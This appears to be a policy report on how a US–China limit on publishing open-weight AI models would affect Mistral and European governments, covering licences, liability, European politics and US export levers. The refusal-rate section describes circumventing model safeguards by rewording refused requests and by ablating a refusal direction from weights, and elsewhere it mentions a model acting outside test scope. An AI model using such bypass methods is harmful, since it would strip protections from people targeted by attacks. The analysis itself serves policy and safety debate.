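Mistral tends to restrict models that businesses would pay for. Mistral (2024) introduced the non-production licence for its programming model Codestral in a post that praised openness and accused established companies of using the debate to protect their position. Later versions of Codestral have no public weights, according to rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds*. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025) makes weights available to the public but excludes companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

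Mistral's terms for its largest models fit the idea that competition forces openness. Large 2 was for research only. Then DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, other Chinese companies followed with strong free models, and Mistral released Large 3 under a licence with almost no conditions. Large 4, which compares better with its Chinese rivals, has a restriction again. But Medium 3 doesn't fit, since Mistral kept it closed even though R1 had appeared four months earlier. The sample is also far too small to separate the effect of competition from that of other changes, including Mistral's need for money.

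Judging by its record, Mistral would probably try to sell a scarce model privately first. It might well publish the model eventually, because it has more than once opened a product line that it had previously restricted.

### Would it publish what both powers had called too dangerous?

Mistral already releases its strongest models in stages. It first offered a moderated preview of Large 4 on its own servers. Mistral says security companies, other vetted partners and state authorities tested the same model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". It released the weights three weeks after the preview.

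This was a real precaution, since Mistral could have changed the model in response to problems found in those three weeks, while it still held the only copy. But on the first day of the preview, Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Announcing a date would have been unwise if the company expected that its tests might stop the release. The authorities may have seen the model earlier, and Mistral may already have known what they thought.

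KIberblick, a German news site, reports that Mistral noticed after the preview that Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's systems. The company published the model anyway and promised stronger safeguards in the coming months. People who run their own copies will get those safeguards only if they install a new version, which an attacker has no reason to do.

That decision is the best available evidence of how Mistral weighs such a danger, but Mistral made it when Chinese models with similar abilities were free. The company could reasonably think that its own release added little to the danger. Under a deal, it could no longer make that argument. Mensch has a low opinion of the American safety debate, so a bare announcement from Washington and Beijing would probably not persuade him, but a published demonstration of an automated attack on a power grid might.

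### What a 96.6 percent refusal rate means

Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. Kimi K3 refused 94 percent, GLM-5.3 87 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro 51 percent. Mistral took the requests from three public test sets, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, and averaged the results.

The model complied with 3.4 percent of the requests, but an attacker could get it to comply with more by rewording those it refused, even without changing the weights. If each rewording had an independent 3.4 percent chance of success, the attacker would have a 29 percent chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 50 percent chance within twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, and some requests might never work. But when the attacker runs a private copy, no provider can count the attempts or close the account.

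An attacker can also make a request without revealing malicious intent. Stanciuc reports that some customers use Large 4 to search their own applications for ways in. Mistral advertises that the model does such work when closed models refuse. Finding a flaw in a bank's software takes the same steps whether the bank or a thief makes the request, and a model running on the user's machine can't verify who owns the target.

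The deeper weakness is that training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't remove its ability to fulfil them. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open models depended largely on a single direction in each model's internal activity, a pattern that appeared when the model was about to refuse. They edited the weights to erase that direction, without further training, and the models then answered most harmful requests and lost little of their other ability. One person can edit a model this way and post the result for others to use.

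So the refusal rate is some evidence of how Large 4 behaves on Mistral's servers, where the company controls the weights and can add filters. It is a very weak reason to publish a model above the limit. Removing dangerous material from the training data would protect better, but for cybersecurity that is hard to do without also making the model worse at defence and ordinary programming.

### Liability, insurance and customers' fears

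A company whose published model contributed to a disaster could face lawsuits as well as the fines in the AI Act. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, or damage to private property and data without proving that the producer was careless. They still have to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, which would be difficult if a criminal had retrained the model first. Companies can't claim under the directive and would have to rely on national negligence law.

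It is also unclear whether a file of weights would count as a defective product in the way that a faulty app does. But a release limit would strengthen victims' cases, because a developer could hardly call an attack unforeseeable after two governments had agreed to withhold similar models for fear of one. The standard disclaimer in an open licence would give the developer little protection, since most victims would never have accepted the licence.

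Insurers dislike losses that arrive all at once, and one published model could be involved in attacks on thousands of companies in the same month. Several American insurers asked regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. A release limit would give them an easy way to define such an exclusion. A developer can legally go without this kind of cover, but large customers and the banks that finance data centres often insist on it, and Mistral needs both.

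Customers would be divided. Security companies and some governments would want the model. A bank might want it too, but not after criminals used it against the bank. Large customers could also worry that a supplier in open conflict with Washington would have trouble getting chips. Many of them chose Mistral for continuity, so they might prefer a private licence to a public release.

Mistral, a €21 billion company, has more to lose in each of these ways than a new company with little revenue and few customers. The new company might therefore accept a risk that Mistral would refuse. Training Large 4 took about 5.6 million chip-hours, which would cost around $20 million at $4 an hour, before salaries and failed experiments. A small start-up with one rich backer could pay for a run of that size, though hiring people who can make a competitive model would be harder.

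### Publishers that don't need to make a profit

Public research institutes have different motives. Scientists can check and build on each other's work only if they can download it, and research careers depend on publication. Some institutes also want to serve languages that companies neglect. The Swiss institutions behind Apertus released its training methods along with its weights, and included Swiss German and Romansh in the training. Licensing the model privately would defeat the purpose of their project, and they would not profit more from secrecy if Chinese competition disappeared.

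They also have fewer legal worries. The new product liability rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and that exemption would probably cover a model released by a university.

Researchers who publish open models can still take care to prevent misuse. The team that built BLOOM, a large open model trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022, wrote a licence prohibiting a list of harmful uses. A research institute also loses little by waiting six months, since it has no quarterly sales to protect. Its scientists might well accept a release limit if they could see the evidence for it, and resist one based on secret tests.

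Europe has public supercomputers that could train large models. JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. If each can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in training, the machine could reach 10^26 operations in about four months. Mistral's cluster for Large 4 would take ten months. But scientists from many fields share JUPITER, and a model developer would have to persuade its managers to turn away climate and physics research for those four months. Institutes also struggle to match what companies pay the engineers who do the later stages of training.

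Whoever grants a developer that much time on a public supercomputer can attach conditions. A government could require the developer to publish the model, or could stop the project before training began if it feared publication.

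## Whether European governments would join, tolerate or defy a deal

European governments would probably keep allowing developers to publish model weights at first, since that is their present policy and continuing it requires no new decision. None has said publicly what it would do about a US–China release limit. Britain looks the easiest to persuade and France the hardest, because Mistral is French. But most of what these governments want from AI doesn't depend on publishing weights, so a deal that took account of their interests could persuade them to join.

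### The Commission's two aims

In September 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that "a European AI is crucial for our independence", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *New Europe must emerge*. A year later she told the European Parliament that Europe did not need to "develop the frontier technology" to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, call this a major shift. If Brussels no longer expects Europe to build the strongest models, it would lose less from a limit on publishing them.

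She also called for Europe to "pace the frontier", echoing Dario Amodei's appeal for slower development. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, treats the speech as support for a slowdown, but the plans listed in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) are more modest. The Commission would ask the main laboratories how Europe could support the industry's own efforts, and keep working with "like-minded partners" on testing models, verification and early warning. The listed plans include no limits on open or closed models.

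Three months earlier, the European Commission had put more weight on independence. Its *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) defines technological sovereignty as the ability to develop, control and scale critical technologies while resisting foreign interference, and includes open source among the means of achieving it. In Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package*, staff of OpenForum Europe, which campaigns for open source, call the strategy the Commission's most ambitious commitment of its kind. Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* describes a "bet on the European open source frontier AI", but warns that the resulting models could still depend on data outside European control.

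The strategy offers less support for publishing powerful weights than these descriptions suggest. Its security argument is about source code, which outsiders can read to find and fix flaws, but nobody can read weights that way. The Commission also promises future users of its AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training models, that their "proprietary models" will stay under exclusive EU oversight. A company could therefore train a closed model there and still serve the Commission's idea of sovereignty.

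EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that António Costa, who chairs their meetings, wanted fewer critical dependencies as well as supervision and international cooperation. The leaders plan to discuss AI again in February 2027. They met two weeks after Mistral released Large 4's weights and six days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Neither the Commission nor the French government appears to have reacted publicly to the release or to the US–China dialogue. Their silence is consistent with toleration, although the AI Office may have raised concerns with Mistral in private.

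### France, Germany and Britain

According to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron has made Mistral a standard-bearer for French innovation. After the Dublin meeting, he called for European AI companies to have computing power, capital and customers within Europe. These would help Mistral whether or not it published its best weights. Macron leaves office in May 2027, so his successor may have to decide how far to defend the company.

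France and Britain have already disagreed about an international text on AI. At the summit Macron hosted in Paris in February 2025, France, Germany, China and the EU endorsed a statement calling for AI to be open as well as safe, but Britain and the United States refused to. British officials complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

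Germany has tried to build European alternatives while staying close to American suppliers. It hosted a summit on digital sovereignty with France in Berlin in November 2025. The two governments committed to making Europe more competitive in frontier AI and set up a task force to define digital sovereignty, according to the German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025). The declaration EU governments adopted at the summit supports open source if it is secure, and allows for proprietary technology alongside it.

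Germany joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative in June 2026. German companies have reasons to want good relations with Washington. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) names SAP and Siemens among the European firms that showed interest in a US programme for selling complete packages of American AI abroad. Germany has no developer as strong as France's Mistral, so a release limit would threaten German users of open models more than German publishers of them.

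Britain has gone furthest in calling for international limits. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four proposed guardrails:

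1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

The proposal doesn't mention open weights, but the first and fourth guardrails are hard to reconcile with publishing the weights of dangerous models. Nobody can intervene when a stranger's private copy goes wrong, and bad actors will get hold of a file that anyone may download. Britain could still accept the publication of models that had passed tests for dangerous abilities, but it would struggle to defend the release of one that had failed.

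Burnham said the speed and nature of an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before suggested that the attackers had used AI, although the investigation continues. AISI also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

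In 2025 Britain created a government unit to support sovereign AI, but no British company publishes language models as capable as Mistral's. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company that keeps its best models closed. Britain could therefore support a limit on open-weight releases without restricting its own industry much.

### What sovereignty requires

Private licences, which Mistral has already sold to companies, would also give governments most of what they want from sovereign AI. A ministry needs its own copy of the weights, which it can get without a public release. Unless the limit also covered private transfers, France could keep a sovereign model while stopping Mistral from publishing it.

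This weakens the supposed conflict between sovereignty and safety, though some of it remains. Small companies and universities that benefit from free models might not be able to afford a licence. France would also lose influence abroad if developers in India or Brazil could no longer build on the best French models. But a government would find these losses easier to accept than the loss of its own access.

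### Three courses

A government could join the limit by signing an agreement or adopting a similar rule itself. It would be more likely to do so if its own experts had confirmed the danger, or if investigators had traced a serious attack to an open model. A government with no strong AI developer in its country would have less to lose by joining. A government might also join in return for a benefit, such as a guaranteed supply of chips.

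A second possibility is that governments leave publication alone. Ministers can tell Washington that existing law gives them little power to intervene, and tell Mistral that they haven't blocked it. This is attractive while no European model exceeds the limit, because any dispute would concern a release that might never happen. It also suits a divided coalition, or a Commission waiting for national governments to agree.

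Shielding a publisher is the hardest course for a government because it would mean a dispute with both the United States and China, and some blame for later misuse. A government would probably do it only if it believed that the limit existed mainly to protect American companies, or that giving in would invite further demands. Another American order cutting Europeans off from closed models could persuade it of both. If French ministries and the armed forces already relied on Mistral, a foreign threat to the company would look like a threat to the state.

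Washington could cause this outcome by making demands too early. In July 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said of a planned technology dialogue with the United States that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). He was not talking about open weights, but a public American demand that Europe ban a lawful release would probably get the same answer, even from officials who privately disliked the release.

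### Resentment and fear

Europeans have already complained about being left out. In an opinion article, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) concluded from Xi's visit to Washington that Europe "is not part of the conversation" on AI. Nine days before the article appeared, von der Leyen (2026) told the European Parliament in her *State of the Union 2026 Address* that "the fate of Europe must remain in the hands of Europeans". A limit that Washington and Beijing presented as a finished text would offend that principle, whatever it contained.

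Secret evidence would make the resentment worse. CEPA points out that allies cannot see the benchmarks the United States uses to test new models, and cannot be sure it won't change the criteria at will. A government asked to restrain a domestic company would reasonably want to know which tests the company's model had failed.

But Europe would share the danger of a release. Criminals could use a model published in Paris against a hospital in Lyon as easily as one in Ohio. According to CEPA, AISI found it easy to bypass the cybersecurity safeguards on Chinese open models. The German Marshall Fund lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that acted outside the intended scope of tests in 2026. Biological misuse could be worse, because an engineered disease would cross borders wherever it started. But Burnham's statement concentrates on loss of control and cyberattacks, so it is unclear how much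 biological risk alone would influence European governments.

A government worried mainly about cyberattacks might accept a delay of a few months, because software makers can fix many flaws in that time. A government that feared biological weapons would have more reason to support a fixed limit, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer and defenders may not know which disease to prepare for.

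Most European governments would probably fear the models more than they resented the deal if European experts could test the danger themselves. Most EU countries have no developer to protect, so they would share the risk of a release without earning much from it. France would bear most of the losses from withholding the models, but it could not veto an EU law alone. Blocking one normally takes at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the EU's population. France would find such allies more easily if the evidence stayed secret, because other governments could share its objection to the process even if they had no stake in Mistral.

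### Terms that could win consent

The United States and China could include Europe in the talks while they drafted the limit. They would have to decide who represented it, since France has Europe's strongest developer, Britain has experienced testers, and the Commission enforces the AI Act. The Dublin meeting offers a precedent. Costa announced that the EU institutions would negotiate over the war in Ukraine together with Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland, and a similar team could represent Europe on AI. More negotiators would slow agreement, and China might expect the Europeans to side with Washington. But if the Europeans joined only after the two powers had settled the limit, they would have little left to negotiate.

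Access to the withheld models would be more tangible. In July the Commission already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber but was still seeking access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving the model to selected organisations. The US Commerce Department can withdraw access again, however, and GPPi expects any American administration to use access as "a carrot and stick" while American models remain ahead.

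After the June order, European governments would have little reason to trust a simple American promise of access. The United States could make the promise more credible by guaranteeing a long notice period, or by letting a European government hold a copy of the weights in a guarded data centre. American companies would resist sharing copies, because each one increases the risk of theft. China could make a similar offer. European companies already use Kimi and GLM models, so private access to their withheld successors would partly make up for a limit on open releases.

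Europe also needs chips. Von der Leyen said in Dublin that the EU planned seven gigafactories and expected to mobilise about €30 billion for them. The Commission has described a gigafactory as having around 100,000 advanced AI chips, about 26 times as many as were used to train Large 4. Most of those chips would have to come from American companies, so guaranteed deliveries would be valuable to Europe.

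Giving Europe chips in return for its cooperation would shorten its lag and make a later breach more damaging. Washington could spread deliveries over several years, so that a government that left the agreement would lose the remainder. It could also link supply to its exports programme. GPPi thinks Mistral could become the lead model supplier for a US-led package in France under that programme. The exemption allowing this would apply only in the company's home country, so it would be a poor reward for a developer that wants to sell across Europe.

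A common testing scheme would answer the complaint about secrecy, and much of the groundwork exists. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Britain, France, the EU and the United States already belong to an international network of AI testing bodies, though China does not. If European, American and Chinese testers ran the same tests and reached similar results, European ministers would have their own evidence to show Mistral and voters.

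The easiest concession for the US and China to offer would be a threshold above the level of Europe's current models. If they set it at the level of today's best closed model, a European developer might need 8 to 16 months to reach it, and a government could sign now without restricting its companies until then. But some governments would sign only because the deal required nothing of them yet, and would reconsider once their developers reached the threshold. Scheduling the largest chip deliveries for that point would help keep those governments in the deal.

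No government has named its price. The table infers what each might ask for from its recent policy.

| Government | What it would give up by joining | Term most likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral's freedom to publish its best models | Chips, and a threshold Mistral has not yet reached |
| Germany | Free access to stronger open models for its industry | Access that Washington cannot suddenly withdraw |
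| Britain | Little, because it has no comparable publisher | Common tests that build on AISI's work |
| European Commission | Some freedom to set Europe's rules alone | A seat at the drafting |

### Whether Washington would accept a wider agreement

The American government has objected in principle to the sort of agreement that might include Europe. After Xi's visit in September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Europeans are more comfortable with AI treaties, and Europe ratified one in May (Stan, 2026).

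This is a serious problem for the Manchester Compact because the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the text or reduce it to general principles. In September Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Britain can help two sides reach terms, but it can't make the United States accept a kind of agreement that Washington has rejected.

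Kratsios's objection would rule out a body with the power to forbid an American release, but it need not rule out a small group of five or six governments that agreed on a threshold and each enforced it under national law. The common testers would report results and leave the decisions to governments. Kratsios made his objection while defending a dialogue with China, so he evidently accepts some international commitments on AI. The United States also leads Pax Silica, which has a limited membership and, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, an internal hierarchy.

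Pax Silica would be a poor framework for such an agreement. China is outside it, and European governments have not approached it as a bloc. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reported that Britain had signed while the EU still had not. When Washington tried to turn the initiative into a wider economic security pact in November, EU countries objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate (Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026)). They would probably raise the same objections to a loosely worded release limit.

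CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (April 2026) judged a grand AI agreement between Europe and the United States unfeasible for the time being. It made that judgment when the EU was still outside Pax Silica, which the EU has since joined. A limit on publishing model weights would also be much narrower than a grand agreement. Trump has rejected calls to slow frontier development, but such a limit would let American companies keep training and selling their strongest models.

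### One holdout

Even a group that included most of Europe could fail because of one country. Suppose ten countries could each host a developer capable of exceeding the limit, and each had a 95 percent chance of keeping to the limit for as long as it lasted. If their decisions were independent, there would be about a 60 percent chance that all ten kept to it. An EU law would improve the odds by binding many of these countries together, but it would not bind Britain, Switzerland or the United Arab Emirates.

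French consent matters most for now, because it would block the most likely source of a European release for a year or more. After that, former Mistral engineers could start a company elsewhere, or a public institute could train a stronger model on a supercomputer in Germany or Switzerland.

Each country that joined would also give the remaining holdouts more to gain from staying out, because their developers would face fewer rivals, and their governments could ask for more in return for joining. The Emirati official Omran Sharaf told Axios that trusted partners should help to set controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". Countries like the United Arab Emirates would give up least by joining before they had a model strong enough to withhold, so the United States and China could offer them less at that stage.

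## How far the United States could stop European releases

The United States has few ways to stop a European developer from publishing a model that already exists, but it could make the developer's next model much harder to train. It could influence a release mostly through what it might do to the developer afterwards, above all cutting off new Nvidia chips. The risk of losing those chips would probably deter Mistral, which wants a hundred times the computing power that trained Large 4. It would matter less to a developer that planned only one release.

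| Lever | What it affects | How fast Washington could act | Could it stop a model that is already trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for new chips | Training | Days | No |
| Ending support for installed chips | Training | Days, but with a gradual effect | No |
| American cloud services | Training and use | Hours or days | Only if the sole copy is in that cloud |
| Hosting sites | Distribution | Hours or days | It could delay it slightly |
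| US control of weights trained on US technology | Publication | Weeks or months | Only if the developer obeys |
| Access to American models | Development | Hours | No |
| American shareholders | Money for the next model | Months | Probably not |
| Entity List | Supplies for training | Days, once officials agree | No |
| Financial sanctions | The whole business | Days | Only by frightening or paralysing the developer |
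| Tariffs and security guarantees | Government decisions | A threat is immediate, a tariff may take months | Only if a European government steps in |

### New chips

Nvidia is American, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes its best chips. US export controls still cover those chips under the foreign direct product rule, which applies to products made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on American equipment. Almost every advanced AI chip meets that test, whoever designs it.

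A French company doesn't currently need a licence to buy these chips. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the licence requirement that the Commerce Department enforces covers buyers whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or a group of countries that includes China. The department also has a broader requirement that it doesn't enforce. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. It exempted companies from 18 allies, including France, Germany and Britain but not Switzerland or Poland.

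The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule. Congress's auditors found in May 2026 that the rule was still in the regulations, according to the law firm Pillsbury, though some lawyers describe it as rescinded. Washington could revive it but would have to remove the exemption for France.

The Commerce Department could act more quickly by sending a company a private "is informed" letter, which tells it that particular exports now need a licence. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that these letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and that the department has used them to block chip sales to China. A letter to Nvidia could hold up Mistral's next order the same day. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the letters normally concern buyers who may be involved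 in work on weapons of mass destruction, so officials would have to stretch that reasoning to cover a French software company.

Washington could also allow the sale and attach conditions. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications to sell certain chips to China. One condition, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, requires companies that rent out the chips to verify that weights trained on them will go only to users listed on the licence, unless the bureau agrees otherwise. An open release gives the weights to everyone, so a similar condition on European orders would forbid it while letting the developer train models and license them privately.

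Recent restrictions on Chinese companies show how much a cutoff can achieve. Since 19 November 2026, Chinese companies have needed licences to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in foreign data centres. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the end of a gap in the controls that China had exploited "for years" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in the Business Times, says Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses this access completely. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the new rule could delay it until 2027.

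Yet four days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it had built from an existing model. The restrictions slowed models that still needed computing power but did not delay GLM-5.4, which was already ready. If the interval between Mistral's releases also doubled, Europe would progress at about half its present pace.

### Chips already in Europe

The United States can't easily stop a European company from using chips it has already installed. Export rules mainly govern sales, shipments and transfers, so an owner normally needs no new licence to keep using its hardware. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips have no kill switch that could disable them remotely.

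American suppliers could stop sending spare parts and software updates, which would wear a cluster down over several years. The United States would lose little sales revenue directly, but other foreign customers would see that the support they had paid for could end for political reasons. Some would keep larger stocks of parts or look for other suppliers.

### American cloud services

Smaller European developers often rent chips from American cloud companies, which could end a training run within hours. A developer that kept its only copy of the weights in the same cloud could also lose the model. Mistral avoids this risk by training in its own data centres. Some of its customers do run its models in American clouds, but they could move the files elsewhere.

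The legal basis is weaker than for chips. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give the bureau clearer authority over remote access, but it was still pending in June.

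The January 2025 rule worked indirectly, by warning cloud companies that train very large closed models for customers outside the exempted allies. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces the warning that a cloud company could share the blame if its customer later exported the weights without a licence. Washington could extend the warning to customers in France and to open models. That would hurt American cloud companies, whose European rivals already advertise protection from such orders.

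### Hosting sites and direct file-sharing

Developers most often publish models on Hugging Face and GitHub. Both sites belong to American companies, and either company could remove a model within hours. No current rule clearly lets American officials order the removal of a lawful French model, so they would probably start by asking the companies to remove it. If Hugging Face did, the developer would lose some users, because many programs download models from the site automatically.

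Having a hosting company delete a model would not prevent its publication. Mistral released its first model in September 2023 by posting a BitTorrent link. People who download a file through BitTorrent also send pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy for a company to delete. At half a byte per parameter, a model the size of Mistral's Large 4 takes up about 525 gigabytes. One server with a 10-gigabit connection could send a full copy every seven minutes, or about 200 a day, even if none of the recipients passed it on.

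Pressure on hosting sites would also meet opposition within the United States. An American site could argue in court that the Constitution protects its right to publish the files. Many American businesses depend on open models, and CEPA reports that nearly 200 start-ups wrote to the administration to defend their access to Chinese ones.

### Whether US law covers published weights

American export regulations exclude most information and software that is already public, provided people may pass it on freely. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects the exclusion to the constitutional value of free access to information.

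The exclusion currently covers weights, and even the January 2025 rule did not control published weights. Mistral's Large 4 probably qualifies because its licence lets anyone pass on the files. The licence might raise a doubt because it requires companies that sell hosted access to get permission.

Commerce could change this by adding weights above the release limit to the files that remain controlled even when published. Those files already include certain encryption software and files for making guns, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. In January 2025, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it was "not today imposing controls on open-weight models", because their benefits outweighed the risks "for now". At the time, no open model was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

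The 2025 rule also shows how such a control could apply in France. Under it, the United States claimed authority over closed weights trained abroad with more than 10^26 operations if the developer used chips that fall under US law. The most direct way for the United States to block publication would be for Commerce to extend that claim to open weights. A French company would then need an American licence to publish such a model in France, even if it had bought its chips years earlier.

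French courts would have no duty to enforce the American rule. US officials could punish the company through its American assets, suppliers and staff, but they could not seize the file from a server near Paris. By applying the rule, they would also signal to every foreign customer that buying an Nvidia chip gives Washington a say over whatever the customer makes with it.

### The June 2026 order

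The US government has used its power over finished models against an American company. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order that made it shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered even its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same software flaws.

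Lutnick relied on a 2018 law allowing interim controls on emerging technology and on a regulation covering exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown calls using those powers against every foreigner unprecedented. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether answering a user's prompt is an export, because the user never receives the weights. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

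The order needed little preparation. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from start to finish. The department first reviewed its security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

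The episode showed that Washington can switch off a closed American model within hours, but it is much weaker evidence about a European open one. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control works only on something that "lives in one place", as Anthropic's models did. In the same period, Moonshot and Z.ai released new open models that Lutnick could not switch off.

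The order's side effects appeared quickly. Saif Khan, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, noticed more calls for sovereign AI and expected much of the world to lean somewhat further towards Chinese open models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* also quotes Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, who said the AI industry was "kind of frozen in place" while it waited for clearer policy. Rozenshtein had warned that a long ban could weaken confidence in American AI. The order lasted less than three weeks, which is too short to judge what a lasting ban would do.

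### Withholding American models from Europe

Washington could aim a similar order at a single European developer or country. A developer under such an order would lose American coding assistants and the outputs of American models, a possible source of training data. That would slow its next model, though perhaps not by much, since American companies already restrict distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history because doing so was a way to extract the model's reasoning.

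European governments and businesses might have more to lose than the developer. After the June order ended, Anthropic continued with plans to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Axios. They would use it to find and fix flaws in their software. Losing that access after a European release would weaken their defences just as attackers gained a stronger tool. Some of the resulting attacks would hit American companies that operate in Europe.

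### Mistral's American shareholders

At least nine of the 23 investors that Mistral named in its September 2026 funding round are American. PSG Equity helped lead the round, and the others are Advent, Andreessen Horowitz, BlackRock, General Catalyst, Hillspire, Lightspeed, Nvidia and Salesforce Ventures. South Korea's Samsung was the main investor. The Scaleup Europe Fund also helped lead the round, and ASML, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg took part.

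An investor who owns shares can veto a release only if it also controls the board or has a contractual right to block it. Mistral's announcement doesn't give the size of anyone's stake or voting power. American shareholders could argue against publication or refuse to join the next funding round. Nvidia could apply more pressure than the rest because it also supplies Mistral's chips.

Washington could forbid Americans to invest more in Mistral. The Treasury already restricts American investment in some Chinese AI companies, though it would need new authority to treat a French company the same way. A ban would make Mistral's one-gigawatt plan harder to finance, but it would not affect a model already trained. It would also hurt the American funds that had invested early and needed new investors to buy their shares, and those funds would probably lobby against it.

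### Blacklists and sanctions

If the US Commerce Department put Mistral on its Entity List, suppliers anywhere in the world would need a licence to send the company goods, software or technology covered by US export law. Mistral would lose access to new chips and many spare parts. Americans could still download its models, because the list doesn't restrict what people receive from a listed company.

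A listed company might try to buy through a subsidiary. The department wrote a rule to prevent this, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it. According to PolicyRisk's *Feds Slash Firearm Export License Rules for U.S. Makers*, the suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027.

Financial sanctions are much harsher. Under a 1977 emergency-powers law, the Treasury can freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Foreign banks usually comply too, because they need access to dollars. In 2025 the United States sanctioned the French judge Nicolas Guillou for his work at the International Criminal Court. He said he then lost accounts with American companies and had trouble with European banks. Similar sanctions could, within days, leave Mistral unable to pay staff or service its loans.

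Even this law does not let the president block trade in "informational materials", and AI models arguably qualify, according to the Harvard Law Review. If a court agreed, the Treasury could still ruin the company but could not use the law to stop Americans from receiving its weights.

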